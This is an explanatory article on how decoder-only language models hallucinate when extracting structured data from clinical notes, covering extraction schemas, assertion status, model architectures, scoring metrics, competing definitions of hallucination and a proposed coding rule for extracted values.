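# Hallucination and ungrounded answers when decoder-only language models extract structured data from clinical notes

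## How language models turn clinical notes into structured data

Clinical information extraction converts free-text medical notes into structured data, meaning named fields that researchers can store in a database and count. Doctors record much of what they learn about a patient in prose, so a hospital that wants to know how many of its patients with a given disease smoke must either pay people to read the notes or use software. Since about 2023, that software has increasingly been a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produces its answer one fragment of text at a time. Such a model can fill a field with a value that the note does not support. Researchers usually call this error hallucination, and it is hard to spot afterwards because an invented test result in a table looks just like a real one.

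### What hospitals and researchers use extraction for

US hospitals must report their cancer cases to registries, so trained registrars read pathology reports, operative notes and radiology findings and fill in hundreds of variables by hand. According to Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, local registrars process hundreds of cases a year, spending several hours on each, and the state registry can take up to three years to produce research-ready data. They tried five language models on the records of 5,939 patients in North Carolina. Even after they kept only five types of report from the period around diagnosis, the median patient had 39 reports, or about 36,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The best models matched the registry's exact date of diagnosis or treatment about 55% of the time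 and came within 30 days of it about 85% of the time. This accuracy is poor for a registry, which stores a single date, but it may be enough for finding recently diagnosed patients.

Researchers also use extraction to assemble cohorts, groups of patients whose records they study together. Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026) did this for lymphedema in *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*. Lymphedema is a chronic swelling, and hospitals have few measurements of it in tables. In eye care, *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* combines GPT-4o with hand-written rules to collect visual acuity, eye pressure, medications and which eye each finding concerns.

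Among these uses, trial screening has been tested most directly. *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a coordinator needs about 20 minutes per patient to check a chart against a trial's entry criteria. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening by staff or by a language-model tool. Over the same period, the tool's arm produced 458 eligible patients and 35 enrolments, compared with 284 and 19 in the manual arm. Staff briefly reviewed the charts that the tool had marked as eligible, so these results are for the tool and staff combined.

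### One note and its correct record

Take an invented note from an eye clinic:

> 68-year-old woman with dry macular degeneration in both eyes, taking AREDS vitamins for it. Mother had macular degeneration. Denies smoking. Visual acuity: right eye 20/40.

Macular degeneration damages the central part of the retina. The dry form is more common and usually progresses more slowly. AREDS vitamins are a supplement named after the Age-Related Eye Disease Study. An acuity of 20/40 means that the patient must stand at 20 feet to read what a person with normal sight reads at 40. The note contains no acuity for the left eye, and a reader cannot tell whether nobody measured it or someone forgot to write it down.

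A correct structured record of this note looks like this:

```json
{
  "age": 68,
  "sex": "female",
  "findings": [
    {"name": "dry macular degeneration", "eye": "both", "status": "present"},
    {"name": "macular degeneration", "status": "relative", "who": "mother"},
    {"name": "smoking", "status": "denied"}
  ],
  "medications": [
    {"name": "AREDS vitamins", "dose": null, "status": "present"}
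  ],
  "visual_acuity": {"right": "20/40", "left": null},
  "relations": [
    {"from": "AREDS vitamins", "type": "given for", "to": "dry macular degeneration"}
  ]
}
```

The diseases and the vitamins are entities, medical items that the note names. "Both" and "20/40" are attributes, details about an entity or a test. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) annotated 1,588 notes in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*. They used four types of entity (problems, tests, drugs and other treatments) and 16 types of attribute, including severity, dosage, body location and lab value.

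A relation is a stated link between two entities, and its type matters as much as the entities it links. The standard list of types comes from a 2010 competition run by i2b2, a US research programme that released de-identified hospital notes for software teams to work on. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* lists these types. A treatment can improve, worsen or cause a problem, and a doctor can give a treatment for a problem or withhold it because of the problem. Other types cover what a test reveals or investigates, and one problem indicating another. The eye-clinic note supports "given for" but not "improves". AREDS vitamins may well slow the disease, but the clinician wrote nothing about their effect on this woman.

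### Assertion status

A list of the medical terms in a clinical note is a poor description of the patient. For example, one woman's note contains the word "smoking" because she denies smoking, and mentions "macular degeneration" twice, once as her own condition and once as her mother's. An assertion status label addresses this by marking whether a finding is present, denied, historical or someone else's.

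i2b2's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2010) made the classification of assertions one of three tasks, beside the extraction of entities and of relations. The competition used six labels: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, and associated with someone other than the patient. Conditional covers a man who gets short of breath on one flight of stairs; hypothetical covers the pain in "take as needed for pain". Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, uses seven labels, because a patient's own past disease needs a place apart from both current disease and family history. Hu and colleagues split the matter differently, with separate attributes for negation, certainty and the person concerned. Their scheme is clumsier to read but can express something that a single label cannot, such as a mother who did *not* have glaucoma.

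How often status matters depends on the kind of note. In the outpatient notes they used for training, Hu and colleagues marked 85,457 problems and 46,218 pairings of a problem with a negation. Negations are probably so common there because outpatient notes carry long checklists of symptoms that the patient does not have. In the team's intensive-care notes, the ratio was closer to one negation for every five problems. Relatives' diseases are much rarer. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) gives label counts for the i2b2 data in which 131 of 12,592 findings belong to someone other than the patient. A program that assigned them all to the patient would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of this error. People and their tools make this mistake too. Stinard found eight questions for which the *ClinicalBench* answer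 key recorded a family history as the patient's own disease.

Denying something in a note is also different from not mentioning it. The 2006 i2b2 competition on smoking status had separate classes for "non-smoker" and "unknown", according to *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records*. The 2008 competition on obesity had both "absent" and "unmentioned", according to *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus*. In the eye-clinic record, smoking is "denied" and the left-eye acuity is empty. It would be wrong to leave smoking empty or to enter the acuity as "denied".

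### JSON

The record above is in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), the text format in which most extraction systems now ask language models to answer. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines its grammar. Curly brackets enclose an object, which is a set of name/value pairs with a colon between each name and its value. Square brackets enclose an array, which is an ordered list. Only text goes in quotation marks, so the age is written as `68` but the acuity as `"20/40"`, because a fraction with a slash is not a valid JSON number. The word `null`, in lower case and without quotation marks, stands for an empty value, which in this record means that the note does not state one.

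Every program that reads JSON must accept text that follows the grammar. Text that breaks the grammar, for example because of a missing bracket or an introductory sentence before the record, may stop the program. Other faults are harder to notice. Bray warns that if a record contains the name "left" twice with different values, the receiving software's behaviour is unpredictable, and many programs keep only the last value.

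A schema specifies which fields a record should have, which JSON itself leaves open, along with their types and allowed values. For example, it might require that "eye" be "left", "right" or "both". Neither JSON's grammar nor an ordinary schema ensures that the values are true. If the record had `"left": "20/30"` instead of `"left": null`, it would still be valid JSON and would probably satisfy the schema.

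### Three kinds of model

Early extraction systems relied on dictionaries and hand-written patterns. According to *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the field moved to encoder models in about 2016 and to large language models in 2023. These architectures differ in what they can output, which directly affects hallucination.

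**An encoder tagger** labels each token of the note. Encoders, of which BERT is the best known, process the words before and after a token together. The labels usually follow the BIO scheme, which *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?* (2025) explains: B marks the beginning of an entity, I marks a token inside it, and O marks a token outside any entity. In the eye-clinic note, "dry" would get B-problem, "macular" and "degeneration" would get I-problem, and the following "in" would get O. Further classifiers then classify each entity's status and link the entities that belong together, and ordinary code assembles the record.

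Each of these steps can go wrong. A tagger can drop "dry" or label the vitamins as a disease, and a status classifier can attribute the mother's disease to the daughter. But a tagger cannot generate words, so the text it extracts always comes from the note. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) reports a real case involving the same disease. The researchers gave a BERT model, trained to answer questions by selecting a passage, a note in which the doctor recommended AREDS vitamins, and asked what can slow the progression of macular degeneration. The model selected "dry macular degeneration", which is useless as an answer but does appear in the note.

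**An encoder-decoder** has two parts. The encoder reads the whole note, as a tagger does, and turns it into lists of numbers. The decoder then writes new text token by token, using those numbers at every step. Google's T5 is an example. Trained on pairs of notes and records, it could write the eye-clinic record directly, including "female" where the note has "woman". But even with a separate encoder to read the note, the decoder can write any token in its vocabulary, so it could also invent an acuity for the left eye, which a tagger could not do.

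A decoder-only model, such as GPT, Llama or Claude, processes the instructions, the note and the record so far as one continuous text, with no separate reading stage, and repeatedly predicts what comes next. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in a study of lung-clinic notes. Suppose the note gives no value for the left eye, and the model has written `"right": "20/40", "left":`. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The correct continuation is `null`, but an opening quotation mark followed by 20/30 is equally grammatical and may be quite probable given how eye notes usually run. Nothing in the basic procedure limits the choice to words in the note.

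The same freedom makes these models convenient. A tagging system needs training examples and often a separate model for each step; Hu and colleagues used one BERT model for entities and another for relations. A decoder can take its task as a written instruction. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built on clinical text, explains each i2b2 assertion label in a sentence and has the model list every problem with its label.

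Free-text output also loses the position of each entity in the note. A tagger labels particular words, whereas a decoder that returns the string "macular degeneration" does not show whether the phrase came from the first sentence of the eye-clinic note or from the one about the mother. To address this, *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?* had its decoders produce BIO labels as well, and Hu and colleagues had theirs mark the entities inside the original sentence. Both designs make a decoder's output more like a tagger's and easier to compare with the note.

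### Scoring a record

Researchers score these systems against a gold standard, a set of values that human experts have recorded from the same notes. Chen and colleagues at Stanford had three lung specialists separately answer ten yes/no questions about each of 100 notes, then meet to agree on a single answer to each question. The specialists' first answers matched the agreed ones 96.2% of the time, so even experts make mistakes or disagree on about one answer in 26.

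Routine hospital data are a weaker reference standard. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* used such data as its reference in radiation oncology, and manual review found that about 7.5% of the reference values in the test set did not match the reviewed values. Such errors can make a correct model appear to hallucinate, because a drug that the model found but the human annotator missed has no counterpart in the gold standard.

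Comparison with the gold standard produces three counts. A true positive is an extracted value that matches, a false positive is an extracted value that does not, and a false negative is a gold-standard value that the system failed to produce. From these follow

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

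Precision is the share of the output that is right, recall is the share of the right answers that the system found, and F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either is low. The trial-screening system of Syed and colleagues illustrates these measures, counting patients instead of extracted values. Experts judged 11 of 149 patients eligible. The system picked 12 patients, of whom 9 were among the 11. Precision is therefore 9/12, or 75%, recall is 9/11, or 82%, and F1 is 0.78. Accuracy, the share of all 149 decisions that were right, is 97%, but a program that rejected every patient would have reached 93%. With only 11 eligible patients, the estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for recall of 52% to 95%.

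For the eye-clinic note, an invented left-eye acuity is a false positive and lowers precision. Leaving out the vitamins is a false negative and lowers recall. A correct `null` changes neither figure, so F1 gives no direct credit for correctly leaving a field empty. The scores also depend on what counts as a match. Hu and colleagues report exact scores, which require the same type and the same first and last word, and relaxed scores, which require only an overlap. Under exact scoring, "macular degeneration" without "dry" is a false positive and lowers precision as much as an acuity that nobody measured.

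## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Precision counts a clipped phrase and an invented one equally as errors, so anyone who wants to report a hallucination rate must first decide which errors to include. Researchers make this choice differently. An early study of eye-clinic notes is a useful first example because the team named several kinds of failure without defining them closely, but printed enough raw output for readers to check the labels.

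### Twelve models and 320 eye notes

In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Knowledge Graph Construction*, Arsenyan, Bughdaryan and colleagues (2024) wanted to turn doctors' notes into a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical entities. This is the study in which a BERT model output "dry macular degeneration" as the thing that slows macular degeneration. They had about 360,000 notes from the Macula and Retina Institute in Glendale, California, but tested their method only on age-related macular degeneration. After they dropped near-duplicates and very short notes, 320 notes on the disease remained.

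A retina specialist and a clinical research coordinator on the team read these notes and agreed on a gold standard of 11 treatments, 8 factors and 8 coexisting findings (symptoms, tests and other things that accompany the disease). The factors were drusen (deposits under the retina), genetics, smoking and five kinds of damage inside the eye.

The team then gave each model one note at a time with a question built from one of 15 templates, such as what treats the disease. They discarded improbable answers and every "I do not know". A link entered the graph only if the model had returned it about ten times across the notes.

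Three of the 12 models were encoders from the BERT family, two were encoder-decoders (FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2), and seven were decoder-only. The team tested the encoder-decoders and the decoder-only models with a bare question, with worked examples, with a general instruction, and with a longer "guided" prompt of their own. The guided prompt told the model to use only the note, not its own knowledge, and to list entities separated by commas, under a label for their type, without explanation. If the note did not contain the answer, the model had to write only "I do not know".

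Of the seven decoder-only models, only WizardLM-70B, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna-33B produced output that the team's software could use, and they did so only with the guided prompt. BioGPT, OPT, OPT-IML-MAX and BLOOM failed with every prompt. The table lists precision and then recall for the three models that succeeded and for FLAN-UL2, the best model overall.

| Model, guided prompt | Treatments | Factors | Coexisting findings |
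|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-UL2 (encoder-decoder) | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.875 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| WizardLM-70B | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.875 | 0.50 / 0.875 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.65 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.875 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.46 / 0.75 |

WizardLM extracted nearly everything that FLAN-UL2 did, but a larger share of its answers was wrong in every category. Half of the coexisting findings it returned were wrong, compared with one in fifty for FLAN-UL2.

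Arsenyan and colleagues concluded that encoder-decoders outperform other architectures at this task, but their comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture and training. Both FLAN models had been fine-tuned on large collections of tasks written as instructions. The three decoder-only models that worked had also been trained on instructions or conversations, whereas BioGPT, OPT and BLOOM had been trained mostly to continue text. OPT-IML-MAX is an exception because it failed despite instruction training on about 2,000 tasks. The amount of text also differed, since pretraining used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2, Vicuna and WizardLM but 180 billion for OPT. All 12 models are now old, and the registry and trial-screening studies show that researchers have since come to rely on decoder-only models for this work.

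The scores also measure little about hallucination, because the gold standard is one list for the disease rather than a separate record for each note. Suppose a model reads a note that never mentions smoking and answers "smoking" from general knowledge. Smoking is on the list, so the answer improves the model's score. An invented item that occurs only once is left out of the graph, so it doesn't affect the score. Arsenyan and colleagues give no count of hallucinations for any model. The recall figures also need some caution, because recall over eight items must be a multiple of 0.125, yet one of the published values for coexisting findings is 0.97.

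### Three failures and the outputs behind them

The team described three problems with decoder-only models. Some hallucinated, which the team defined as giving "factually incorrect or nonsensical" responses. Some gave correct answers that did not come from the note. Others gave answers so wordy or repetitive that the software could not process them, even when the content was right.

The paper's appendix presents four outputs as hallucinations, but none contains an invented drug, diagnosis or measurement. BLOOM, asked what slows the disease, wrote "i do not know" and then said over and over that the question was unclear. Given the guided prompt, it wrote an empty label followed by more instructions in the style of the prompt. OPT printed the template's placeholders and copied the prompt several times. BioGPT produced a sentence about not including other entities. These outputs are repetition,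 prompt echo and nonsense, and a program could reject most of them without checking the note.

The invented clinical content is under a different heading, "wrong predictions". In one note, a patient was due to return for IVFA (intravenous fluorescein angiography, a way of photographing the retina with dye). Llama 2 wrote several paragraphs of general information about the disease and expanded the abbreviation as "intravitreal fusion", which is not a medical procedure. The prompt still contained a programmer's reminder to change one of its words, so this was not a clean test. Vicuna received a note that listed four treatments for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels leak under the retina. It answered with advice about a healthy diet, exercise, weight control and not smoking, which is reasonable but appears nowhere in the note.

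The same heading also covers the opposite error, omission. One note stated that the dry form of age-related macular degeneration (ARMD) "can convert to wet ARMD". When asked what the disease can convert to, OPT-IML-MAX answered "I do not know". The guided prompt may have encouraged this answer by offering the phrase.

Some answers the team accepted are no better supported. WizardLM, asked what raises the risk of macular degeneration, returned "family history, diet, lifestyle". The note mentions the family history and recommends vegetables and fish, but doesn't mention lifestyle. BioBERT, an encoder, gave "metamorphopsias or visual changes" as a cause of the disease. Metamorphopsia is distorted vision, which the doctor had asked the patient to watch for as a sign of the disease. An answer can therefore be wrong even when its words are copied exactly from the note, as BioBERT's were.

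The treatment of "I do not know" is also uneven. BLOOM and FLAN-T5 were asked the same question about the same note, which records only that the doctor discussed diet and vitamins. FLAN-T5 answered "vitamins", and the team marked this correct. BLOOM's looping answer began with "I do not know". A strict reader would say that this opening was the right answer, because the note never claims that vitamins slow the disease.

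### Intrinsic and extrinsic, faithful and factual

Arsenyan and colleagues used "hallucination" for output that is false or makes no sense. Research on automatic summarisation had already produced a more useful definition, which compares the output with its source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two types of hallucination under this definition. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination cannot be verified from it. The eye-clinic note gives the right eye's acuity as 20/40 and omits the left eye's, so a value of 20/30 would be an intrinsic hallucination for the right eye and an extrinsic one for the left.

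*CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting hallucinations in clinical documents, separates claims that conflict with the patient's record from wholly fabricated ones. The difference affects how a checker can find the error. *CuraView* gives the example of an appendectomy that never took place. No line in the record contradicts it, so the checker has to search the whole record and treat the lack of any mention as suspicious.

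Huang and colleagues define "extrinsic" in two ways, and the difference matters in medicine. Their introduction applies the term to output that a reader cannot verify from the source, but later in the survey they add "or external knowledge bases". Vicuna's advice about diet and smoking would be a hallucination under the first definition but might not be under the second, since any textbook confirms it. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a study of the reasoning that models write out before answering, is similarly ambiguous. It defines hallucinations as claims "unsupported by the input or medical knowledge", which leaves open whether a claim needs support from both or from only one.

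Huang and colleagues instead divide hallucinations in modern language models into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world or cannot be checked against it. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or from the rest of the model's own answer. An output can be factual but unfaithful, as Vicuna's advice was. It can also be faithful but wrong, as when a clinician types 20/40 for a measurement of 20/400 and the model copies 20/40.

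Extracted data should be faithful to the note. A researcher who counts treatments in 10,000 notes wants to know what the doctors recorded, and a model that fills gaps with textbook knowledge will make patients look more typical than the notes do. If the model corrects a note without flagging the change, nobody can trace the value in the table back to the chart.

Faithfulness, however, is still too broad to use as a single error count. Huang and colleagues include following the user's instructions in it, so a model is unfaithful if it answers a question that the user asked it to translate. By that standard, OPT's copied prompt and an invented acuity are both hallucinations. Ordinary software can catch the copied prompt, but catching the invented acuity requires comparing the output with the note. If a study counts the two errors together, fixing the output format alone may produce a large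 reported improvement.

### Whether a clinical inference is a hallucination

Researchers disagree mostly about values that a competent doctor would infer from the note but that the note does not state. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, reject all such values. Their system summarises clinical notes, then uses a language model to check each sentence of the summary. They instruct the model to accept only what the note states explicitly and unambiguously, and not to use clinical knowledge, plausibility or common sense.

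Their worked example shows why someone might want such a rule. The note describes a mass in the patient's head, says it may be a benign tumour and lists the pathology result as pending. The summary reported a benign tumour as the pathology result and added that cancer had spread to a lymph node. The checker flagged both claims. It also flagged "10-year-old male", on the grounds that the note gave neither age nor gender. The age was invented, perhaps from the phrase "10 days ago", but the note refers to the patient as "he", so even here the strict rule rejected a detail that any reader would accept.

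Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that counting every claim not explicitly stated in the source as a hallucination produces misleading statistics. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and so has an interest in low hallucination rates. They had a language model write a clinical note from each of 100 doctor-patient conversations, then had a judge model check the claims in the notes. When they told the judge to flag everything that nobody had said explicitly, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When they told it to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, and gave it medical dictionary entries to consult, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%.

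These figures show that the definition alone can change a hallucination rate by a factor of almost four. They are weaker evidence that the lenient judge is right, because the paper compares only the rates, and two sets of reviewers can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same ones. The team also changed the instructions and added the dictionaries at the same time, so their effects can't be separated.

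Many of the corrections are hard to dispute. The strict judge had rejected "lisinopril" because the patient called the drug by its brand name, Zestril, and had rejected "postprandial pain" for pain after eating. These values change the wording without adding information about the patient. *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Das, Atmakuri and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with a second pass. The first pass counts a value as hallucinated if it has no explicit support in the text. The second calculates a "rescue rate", the share of those values that turn out to be valid once the software allows for synonyms, spelling mistakes and negations.

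Diagnoses are different. In the conversation that Vachhani and colleagues print in full, a man has burning stomach pain and takes ibuprofen every day. The doctor never names a disease and orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers. The model's note gives the assessment as "Peptic ulcer disease", without a "possible" or a "likely", and the lenient judge accepts this as a valid inference. The diagnosis may well be correct, but the model has turned a suspicion into a finding, the same error that Piya and Beheshti's checker flagged in the tumour case.

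The same note has two more problems that are missing from the team's claim-by-claim analysis. It lists the patient's age as 54, although nobody in the printed conversation mentions his age. It also lists a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year means one pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A reader checking whether claims are medically reasonable can easily miss both errors because they look like ordinary clinical shorthand.

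Vachhani and colleagues make a good argument for models that draft notes for a doctor to sign. Such a model is supposed to help with interpretation, and penalising every inference could lead developers to build tools that leave out useful diagnoses. Extraction, however, starts from a note the doctor has already written. If the doctor left the diagnosis open, entering "peptic ulcer disease" in a table presents the model's inference as the doctor's diagnosis. A researcher who later counts ulcers from that table cannot tell the two apart.

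One option is to annotate the notes under both readings. For i2b2's 2008 obesity competition, experts annotated 1,237 discharge summaries twice. According to *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks*, the "textual" task covered explicit evidence of a disease, while the "intuitive" task covered the patient's status where the summary did not state it. "Unmentioned" was a possible label only in the textual task. Two later studies using the same data, *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes* and *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning*, chose the textual labels as their reference.

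Double annotation takes a lot of work, and a less laborious alternative is to set a rule for each field. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read photographs of handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Prescriptions there usually give a brand name and not the active ingredient, so the benchmark lets models infer the ingredient. An inferred ingredient counts as a fabrication if it is not among the acceptable names that the answer key lists for that drug. In every other field, any value that is absent from the page counts as a fabrication.

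This arrangement suits extraction better than a blanket rule in either direction. Looking up the ingredient of a branded drug has a definite answer that a pharmacist can check, while inferring a diagnosis from symptoms does not. A research team can sort its fields the same way before running a model, so that coders don't have to argue about each value afterwards.

### Omissions and other wrong values

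Some researchers also count missing information as hallucination. In *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025) used open-weight models to summarise hospital discharge reports for patients. One summary, by Qwen2.5, gave the patient's age as 45, which was not in the report, and left out liver tests requested twice in the report. They classify the age as an unsupported fact and the missing tests as a "faithfulness hallucination". This nearly reverses Huang and colleagues' usage, in which the invented age would be the faithfulness problem. *HAD* (2025), a general scheme for detecting hallucinations, also has a category for omitted information, whereas *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* counts omissions separately from hallucinations.

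Counting unsupported values and omissions separately is better than combining them, because a model can reduce one while increasing the other. A model that leaves every field empty has no unsupported values but omits every value it should have extracted. Similarly, a prompt that makes a model more cautious may remove ten unsupported values and add ten omissions, leaving a combined total unchanged.

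A model's total error count can hide large differences between kinds of error. Das, Ahmed and Sakib report unsupported facts and facts that contradicted the report across 100 summaries per model, though their table leaves out omissions. DeepSeek-v2 had 46 unsupported facts, the fewest of the seven models, but 102 contradictions, more than any model except Phi3. It ranks first on unsupported facts alone and sixth on the two kinds combined.

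The gap is even larger when researchers separate hallucinated values from merely incorrect ones. *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction* (Das et al.) classes 7 of the 4,127 attributes extracted from 40 cancer reports as hallucinated and 1,074 as incorrect. The hallucination rate is therefore about 0.2%, but roughly a quarter of the attributes are incorrect, and anyone planning to use the data would need to know both rates. A real tumour size attached to the wrong tumour might count as incorrect rather than hallucinated, but the paper does not define the boundary precisely enough to be sure.

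These differences make published rates hard to compare. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) found many overlapping taxonomies of language-model errors, but no single accepted one. Until researchers agree on one, they have to publish their coding rule with each rate.

### A coding rule for extracted values

The rule below uses the strict reading by default. It allows rewording, but it allows clinical inference only where the schema permits it. A coder follows the steps in order.

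1. Load the output into the software that will receive it. If the software cannot read it, record a parse failure and stop.
2. If a field is empty or says "not stated", look for the value in the note. If the note contains it, record an omission. Otherwise, record a correct abstention.
3. If a field has a value, write out the full claim as a sentence, including the person, the eye, the status and any link to another entity.
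4. Look for a passage that states this claim. Accept synonyms, abbreviations, brand names and changes of grammar. If there is such a passage, the value is grounded.
5. If the claim follows only by clinical inference, check the schema. Where the schema allows inference for that field, record the value as inferred and report it separately. Where it does not, the value is unsupported.
6. For each unsupported value, record whether the note contradicts the claim or does not address it.
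7. Take the patient out of the claim and ask whether a correct medical statement remains. If so, the value is an outside-knowledge answer. If not, it is a fabricated value.
8. If the model cited a passage, read it. If the passage does not support the claim, record misattributed evidence as well.

The third step prevents the most mistakes. The patient in the eye-clinic note is a 68-year-old woman with dry macular degeneration in both eyes and a right-eye acuity of 20/40, and she denies smoking. A coder who looks up only the word "smoking" will find it, even though "she smokes" does not appear in the note.

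The model entered a left-eye acuity of 20/30, but the note gives no acuity for that eye, so the value is unsupported, though not contradicted. It is fabricated, because the model could not have inferred one patient's measurement from general medical knowledge. If the model had entered 20/40 and cited the sentence about the right eye, the coder would also record misattributed evidence.

The model listed **"anti-VEGF injections"** as a treatment. These drugs block the growth of the leaking vessels in wet macular degeneration. The note does not mention them, but they are a standard treatment for the wet form, so this is an outside-knowledge answer. It is also harmful, because the woman has the dry form and a researcher who identifies wet cases by their treatment would include her by mistake. If the model had recorded the injections as given for *dry* macular degeneration, the general claim that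 they are a standard treatment for that form would also be false, and the coder would record a fabricated value.

**"Smoking" as a risk factor.** This value means that smoking is one of this woman's risk factors, which the note contradicts, at least for the present. Smoking does raise the risk of macular degeneration in general, so the value is an outside-knowledge answer. If the model cites "Denies smoking", the passage is real but does not support the claim. Arsenyan and colleagues would have scored the same answer as correct, because smoking was on their list of factors for the disease.

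**"Age" as a risk factor.** The note says that the patient is 68 but does not connect her age with her eyes. Any ophthalmologist would make that connection, so the classification depends on the fifth step. If the schema covers risk factors that apply to the patient and allows inference, the coder records "age" as an inferred value. If it covers only risk factors that the clinician named, "age" is an outside-knowledge answer. Arsenyan and colleagues mention age among the well-known risk factors, but it is not one of the eight that their annotators found in the notes. Their scoring would therefore have rejected "age" for this patient and accepted "smoking", although she says that she does not smoke.

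**A model can invent a link between two real entities.** Suppose it records that dry macular degeneration caused the 20/40 acuity. The disease and the measurement are both in the note, so the coder should mark both as grounded and only the link as unsupported. Das and colleagues found similar links in their cancer graphs, such as blood pressure leading to other diseases, and called them "causal overreach". Macular degeneration does reduce acuity in general, so the link is an outside-knowledge answer, but a cataract could also explain this woman's 20/40. In one of the real notes in Arsenyan and colleagues' appendix, the doctor had explained to a patient with macular degeneration that the disease was mild and was not what was blurring his vision.

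## Measuring how often models hallucinate in extraction

Researchers can use a coding rule to label each value that a model extracts. To turn the labels into a hallucination rate, they must also choose which notes to test, how far to trust the human annotators, and what number to divide the errors by. The choice of denominator alone can change the rate for the same output from 3.5% to 10.9%.

### A test set with empty fields

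If every note in a test set gives visual acuity for both eyes, the test cannot show whether a model invents a missing value. Teams can easily build such a set by accident, because they pick notes that contain the information they want to extract. For example, *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of software that extracts data from published studies, describes models that were fine-tuned on reports of randomised trials and made up trial details when given documents that were not trials.

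A model will probably leave the visual acuity field empty for a note about a broken wrist. It is more likely to fill the field incorrectly when the note names a test without giving the result, or gives the result for the other eye only. *Dementia-R1* (2026) includes an audit of 600 clinical notes from which the model Qwen2.5-14B had extracted clinical scores. The model had fabricated three scores, all from notes that named the score but gave no value. A test set therefore needs near misses like these as well as notes on unrelated subjects. A team that adds more near misses will find more errors, but it must weight the near misses by how common they are in ordinary notes before it reports an error rate for its hospital.

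Annotators also need separate codes for a finding that the note denies and one that it never mentions. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of AI and prostate scans, uses `true`, `false` and `null`, and reserves `false` for explicit denials. Two clinically trained annotators will independently review the charts of at least 200 randomly chosen patients. In a subset of 50 patients, reviewers will re-examine disagreements among the model and the two annotators to decide whether the model made a mistake or the source was ambiguous. This will help show which disagreements a better prompt could fix, since no extraction method can determine what an ambiguous note means.

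Having two people read every note is expensive, so some teams do it for only part of the sample. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini models and hand-written rules to convert 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables. Three doctors then checked the model output on 171 cases for each section of the summary, and a second doctor also reviewed 50 of them. The team chose 171 by assuming 80% accuracy and accepting a margin of error of 6 percentage points. Of the doctors' 13,744 judgments on individual items, 992 were "ambiguous", and 939 of those concerned the two medication lists. One doctor routinely chose that label when the note gave an incomplete dose or strength, while the others approved similar entries. The percentages for medications therefore depend partly on which doctor checked them.

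### Errors in the gold standard

Annotators can miss values that are in the note, which makes a correct model appear to hallucinate. They can also overlook values that a model invented, so a checker that catches them appears to raise false alarms.

Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, measured how much overlooked hallucinations change evaluation results. They work for Suki AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes, and they studied notes written from conversations, not data extracted from notes. Three clinicians divided 40 reference notes from a public benchmark among themselves and marked 44 of the 1,878 sentences as hallucinated. A judge model checked the same sentences, and an adjudicator reviewed all 150 disagreements. This raised the count to 102 sentences, in 32 of the 40 notes. For example, one reference note describes tenderness in the left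 wrist of a patient who had come about pain in the right arm. With the corrected labels, the same judge's F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.72. However, the adjudicator knew which verdicts were the judge's, so 0.72 is probably too high.

Careful double review reduces such errors without eliminating them. In *Beyond human gold standards*, two reviewers and an adjudicator classified 1,020 abstracts of clinical trials by whether the trial tested a drug. On 88 abstracts, at least four language models disagreed with the human label, and when the reviewers rechecked these, they sided with the models on 38. The original gold standard was therefore about 96.3% accurate, assuming it contained no errors that the models missed. The human labels were right on the other 50 abstracts, so agreement among models justifies rechecking a label but not overwriting it automatically.

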